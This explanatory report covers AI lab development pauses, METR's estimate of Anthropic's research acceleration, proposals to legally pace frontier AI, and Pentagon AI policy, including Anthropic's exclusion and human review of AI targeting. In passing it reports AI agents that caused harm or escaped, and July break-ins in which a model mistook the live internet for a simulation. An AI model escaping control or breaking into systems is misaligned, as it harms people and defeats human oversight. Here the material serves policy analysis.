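Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six months to a year. Mozilla estimated in September that the best freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Six weeks is about a third of that gap.

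These shares are upper limits on the progress lost, because a company that delays one model can use its staff and chips to improve others. OpenAI's 11-day pause was shorter, but it also stopped internal use of the company's best models, which its researchers rely on.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, before it disclosed any of the breaches. It says the six-week delay freed more staff, who helped find and fix over 18,000 security issues, though that total does not separate serious issues from minor ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

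Lost revenue is harder to estimate. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but gives no amount (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no figure either.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced its delay, the Associated Press reported on WPXI, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a heavy loss. In an earlier scenario in the online discussion *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a pause took perhaps $2 billion a day off the company's value, but there Anthropic had to hold back a finished model and stop training another. One day's price is also weak evidence. The shares had been on the market for less than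 two weeks and had recently fallen below their initial price of $83, so other news may have moved them. Investors may also have welcomed the rules that Amodei proposed that day, or thought that better security would prevent an expensive accident.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

A company can delay one model while its research as a whole speeds up. From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In a report on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

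Anthropic's own index of test scores gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of this share. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in more open-ended work.

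If Anthropic advanced at 1.9 times the old pace but stopped completely for six weeks in a year, it would still average about 1.7 times the old pace. It would have to stop for nearly 25 weeks a year to return to the old pace.

METR's figure is also close to the threshold for Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, which is two years of progress in one year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic had not published its own assessment when she wrote, but Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, promised one within weeks.

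Outsiders have few ways to settle the matter. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defends the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The accuracy of these reports matters a great deal because Anthropic introduced them when it dropped its general promise to pause.

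### Restraint, necessity or advantage

Incidents explain the August and September pauses well. Both companies stopped soon after their agents caused harm or escaped, much as the Navy and NASA tightened their rules after losing crews. Some people in the industry also credited *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees had asked the American government to help build a way to slow development. An anonymous commentator who many believe works at OpenAI welcomed the pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

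The evidence for voluntary restraint is stronger in the later cases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, though it did so within days of the September incident. Anthropic delayed pretraining without a new incident, while Google was releasing one model after another. But Anthropic's leaders had spent four months dealing with the July breaches and public alarm about them, so the breaches may have influenced the delay even though it was described as proactive.

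Others suspect that the companies want rules that protect their position. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories shut others out. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious because cheaper Chinese models are threatening the American companies' business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel", although he thinks many of their concerns are sincere.

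This suspicion predates the pauses. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning control over its own regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the fears of the company's leaders were sincere. Sincere people can still propose rules that suit them, and Amodei supports tighter controls on the chips that Chinese rivals need, which would help Anthropic. But he also opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules, positions that would leave Anthropic more exposed to regulation and lawsuits.

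The difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends is consistent with both explanations. A careful company would accept a longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too, as in the trust version of the two-developer example. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would also ask for a stricter rule than its own.

Records of computing use would be more informative. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on refining them anyway. Internal plans from before the decision would show whether a November start was realistic, and usage logs would show what the chips were used for instead. It would also help to know what standard the next model has to meet, and whether Anthropic waits past January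 if the model falls short.

To the extent that incidents drive the pauses, companies should pause less often as more time passes after July, even when tests produce new warning signs. Lobbying records could test the charge of self-interest, since a company seeking protection would support rules that are hardest on small firms and oppose those that are hardest on itself.

### From promises to law

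AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines *pacing* the frontier as controlling when developers in a given country build AI above a set level of capability. Amodei called for this on 12 September. He wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, cooperation between industry and democratic governments on the pace of development, and coordination with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI promised to match it. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the evaluators have had less than the employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

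President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the companies are not legally required to carry it out.

#### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until they could understand and monitor their models better. He suggested measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately.

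Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal computer code. The last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next piece |
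|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Perplexity is hard to improve just by training a model for a particular test. But developers measure it on different texts, and it doesn't reflect abilities that a model gains after pretraining. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, scored about the same. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have reflected most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

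OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea in a statement on 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

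#### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei would give both jobs to the law. His essay proposes five elements:

- Companies must assess the risks of the models they release.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators must work inside the companies.
- A company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
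- A company may not train or release models above certain thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The last two would make delay compulsory for every company they covered, unlike the accord or OpenAI's proposal. They would also depend on the regulator. Le Pogam objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could stop it.

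#### Duties already in force

Existing laws mostly require companies to disclose and manage risks. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test and secure those models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

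The main duties in both state laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens the claim that the laws protect incumbents. Some startups say the laws still create extra compliance work for them, according to Lawfare.

California can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company still writes the framework. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its legal obligations can differ from what it has publicly promised.

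A federal law that could force a delay looks unlikely soon. Democrats gained ground in the November elections and several bills to slow or pause AI are circulating, but Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026), a Hungarian report, says there is no chance of federal regulation under a president who puts winning the race with China above everything else.

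## AI safety limits in the US military

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would force AI companies to slow down, but the American military, one of their customers, had spent the year trying to go faster.

### The January memorandum

Pete Hegseth heads the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. On 9 January 2026 he signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that models do not reliably do what people intend. He did not estimate either risk. He described military AI as a race and set deadlines to match.

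| What Hegseth ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each service, command and agency picks at least three AI projects to speed up | 30 days |
| Officials set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | 90 days |
| Seven leading projects give their first demonstrations | Six months |
| Every contract for AI services permits "any lawful use" | 180 days |
| The newest commercial models are in military use | 30 days after public release |

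Managers must report every month on how fast they are deploying AI, and Hegseth's staff rank projects by speed and impact. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

Hegseth also told officials to remove "blockers", in which he included testing, evaluation and certification, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

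Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But he did not ask for a monthly count of errors or failed tests, so a manager who skips a test looks better in the reports than one who runs it. The 30-day rule also leaves little time for testing, since GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous abilities.

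Some of the barriers may be waste. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes similar orders that Hegseth issued in September for weapons that shoot down drones. They bar one military service from repeating another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change has created a new risk. That saves time and probably reduces safety only slightly. Troops under drone attack also have an obvious reason to want such weapons soon.

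Other parts of the September order shift the burden of proof to those who object. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Commanders must count delay as a risk. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden before *Challenger*'s launch.

Plans for new forces reflect the same thinking. A later strategy for warships and Marine units repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Hegseth also wants a new command for drones and robots. Its planners aim to have it operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

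### The directive on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by a person once someone has switched it on. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), imposes four main requirements:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
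- Engineers must check the hardware and software thoroughly and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions.
- Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review in an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

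The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version defines an "appropriate" level of judgment or specifies who decides. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons that can act alone count as semi-autonomous only because operators must, by policy, use them that way. Because the directive covers weapons, it largely excludes software that recommends targets to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

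Hegseth's January memorandum did not repeal or mention the directive. But the directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board might claim the power to waive the directive's testing rules. It is unclear whether Hegseth intended this.

On 5 June President Trump ordered a new version of the 2023 requirements within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. His aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. A Senate committee approved its own provisions on autonomous weapons that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not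 appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 requirements seem to still apply, though officials know they are temporary.

### Who checks

The Pentagon also has broader principles for what it calls responsible AI, including continuous monitoring of systems in use. In 2022 it set 64 tasks to put them into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, found that 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and its coordinating council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025.

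The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's 378 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most teams had at least begun to apply the principles. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

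A council stopped meeting in 2024, before the January memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have been the cause. The Pentagon had adopted the principles in peacetime, under a government that supported them, and compliance was already weak. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while their office was being restructured. The restructuring followed the office's move to a new part of the department in August 2025.

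The Pentagon's structure adds to the problem. Since that move, the office responsible for AI safety has reported to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whom Hegseth also put in charge of the Barrier Removal Board. The Navy's submarine programme separates these two responsibilities.

### Anthropic's exclusion

Michael also led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed.

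Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. They prohibited other uses, including lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and the sides exchanged draft contracts for three months.

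On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 took effect, Hegseth met Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

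Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and signed the formal designation on 3 March. The designation was narrower than his announcement and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. The military had six months to phase Claude out, so it could keep using it when the war with Iran began. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

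#### What rivals accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted all lawful uses for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI also accepted all lawful purposes, but said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The Pentagon can therefore loosen that limit by rewriting Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

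The "any lawful use" clause applies to all suppliers, as would rules to keep AI companies from undercutting one another on safety, but it forbids suppliers from limiting lawful uses of their models as a precaution. A supplier that wants such limits must give up the military as a customer. Anthropic's exclusion also showed other suppliers that the penalty could extend well beyond the lost contract.

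#### Two courts

The Pentagon had issued its designations under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of the designations. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

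On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and misused the law on sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority said this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in military work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply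 chain label*), and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The government regards a model's refusal of an order in combat as an equipment failure, like a radio that stops working. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that such a failure could "put service members' lives at risk", according to WPXI's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*. The Pentagon cannot inspect a model to learn everything its maker has trained it to refuse, and tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of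 their requests. Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem, but a commander under fire could not wait for that. Michael says that Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the military phone the company for permission when it needed an exception.

Another argument is that any limits on lawful warfare should come from the government, especially when several suppliers might each impose different ones. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a company's terms of service.

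The evidence about Claude weakens the technical part of this case. The ban on autonomous warfare was only a term in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter the model or shut it down once it was in military systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before using it. So the ban could not have stopped a weapon in the middle of a battle. The government's fear makes more sense for future models, because Anthropic might train a restriction into them that the tests miss. The appeals court relied on this possibility.

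Anthropic argues that models such as Claude still make mistakes that their developers cannot predict, and make more of them when they act with little supervision. A person who reviews a proposed target may catch such a mistake, but nobody reviews the targets of a fully autonomous weapon. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and based his objection on the limits of current models. The break-ins that came to light in July support him to some extent, since one of Anthropic's own models kept mistaking the live internet for a simulation, and a weapon that made the same error could fire on a real street as if it were a test range.

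The Pentagon can reply that its directive already requires realistic tests, which would keep an unreliable model out of a weapon even if the contract allowed it. The supplier's ban adds little safety if those tests are thorough, but it may be the only remaining safeguard if officials waive or shorten them. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether the Pentagon will follow its testing rules, and Hegseth had listed testing among the obstacles to remove.

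Both sides also rely on the fact that nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned of hidden biases and of models changing their behaviour. Those risks are a reason for the military to distrust Claude, but they apply equally to the models that replaced it. His warning is also hard to reconcile with a strategy that accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

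Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons may have restricted the military very little at the time. A Pentagon official said in June that the Pentagon's AI did not choose or strike targets on its own. If that is right, the Pentagon excluded a supplier to keep the option of using AI that way later, and the limit was not yet preventing any accidents.

The limit on surveillance is meant mainly to protect Americans' rights. People could still object to a system that tracked millions of Americans even if it worked perfectly and broke no law. Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It also worried that Claude might accidentally collect more about Americans than its user intended. A more reliable model could ease that worry but would not remove the main objection.

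### Human review in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Militaries that use AI to find targets usually say that a person makes the final decision. The protection this provides depends on what that person has time to do.

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, reported on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The system rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 of them. The officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

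The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its systems were tools to help analysts, who must examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot check their accounts, but there were six of them, all with direct experience, so their accounts are serious evidence. The army and the officers both described a human check but disagreed about what it involved, and there was the same doubt about what Ontario's surgical checklists involved in practice.

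Such a check might shrink because shorter reviews save so much time. One officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would need about three years at ten minutes each. An army that wants more targets each day must add reviewers, settle for fewer targets than it wants, or shorten each review.

In Ukraine the main pressure has come from jamming, which both sides use to disrupt the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last part of the flight. Many Ukrainian drones carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and guides the drone to it if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS reported that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army that insists on human control until impact needs several times as many drones for the same number of hits.

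In this arrangement, a person still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian appears. Under the American directive, such a drone would normally count as semi-autonomous. Reports that some drones in Ukraine also choose their own targets are harder to confirm.

The US military confirmed that it used AI in the war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The military has not published enough detail for anyone to judge how closely people reviewed the software's recommendations.

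During the same period the Pentagon changed its doctrine for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a version approved in April without public announcement. It calls the current practice "human in the loop", with people initiating each action, and looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. An attack initiated by AI would proceed unless the monitor stopped it, so fatigue or overload would lead to unwanted attacks instead of the missed ones they lead to under the current practice.

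The new doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems with relying on AI and expands its guidance on protecting civilians. Weeks earlier, the Pentagon had begun investigating a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The report does not link that strike to AI.

### What the secret records could show

The Pentagon loosened its approach to AI safety before the war with Iran began. In January, Hegseth told officials to act as if they were at war, citing the race for military AI. Once the war began, judges had a reason to defer to him. A formal peace may do little to restore the Pentagon's earlier caution if officials still believe they are in a race.

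Public documents show which rules the Pentagon has kept and which it wants to change, but not how often the Barrier Removal Board has waived a test or how many AI errors commanders have recorded. The officials who would have to slow down their work also control the records of harm, as was the case at the Trinity test.

Even someone with full access to targeting records would have to interpret them carefully. If reviewers approved 99% of the targets that software proposed, the software might be very accurate, or the reviewers might be approving almost all targets whether or not they were correct. An army could find out by running an exercise at the pace of real fighting, including targets it knew to be false, and counting how many of those its reviewers rejected.
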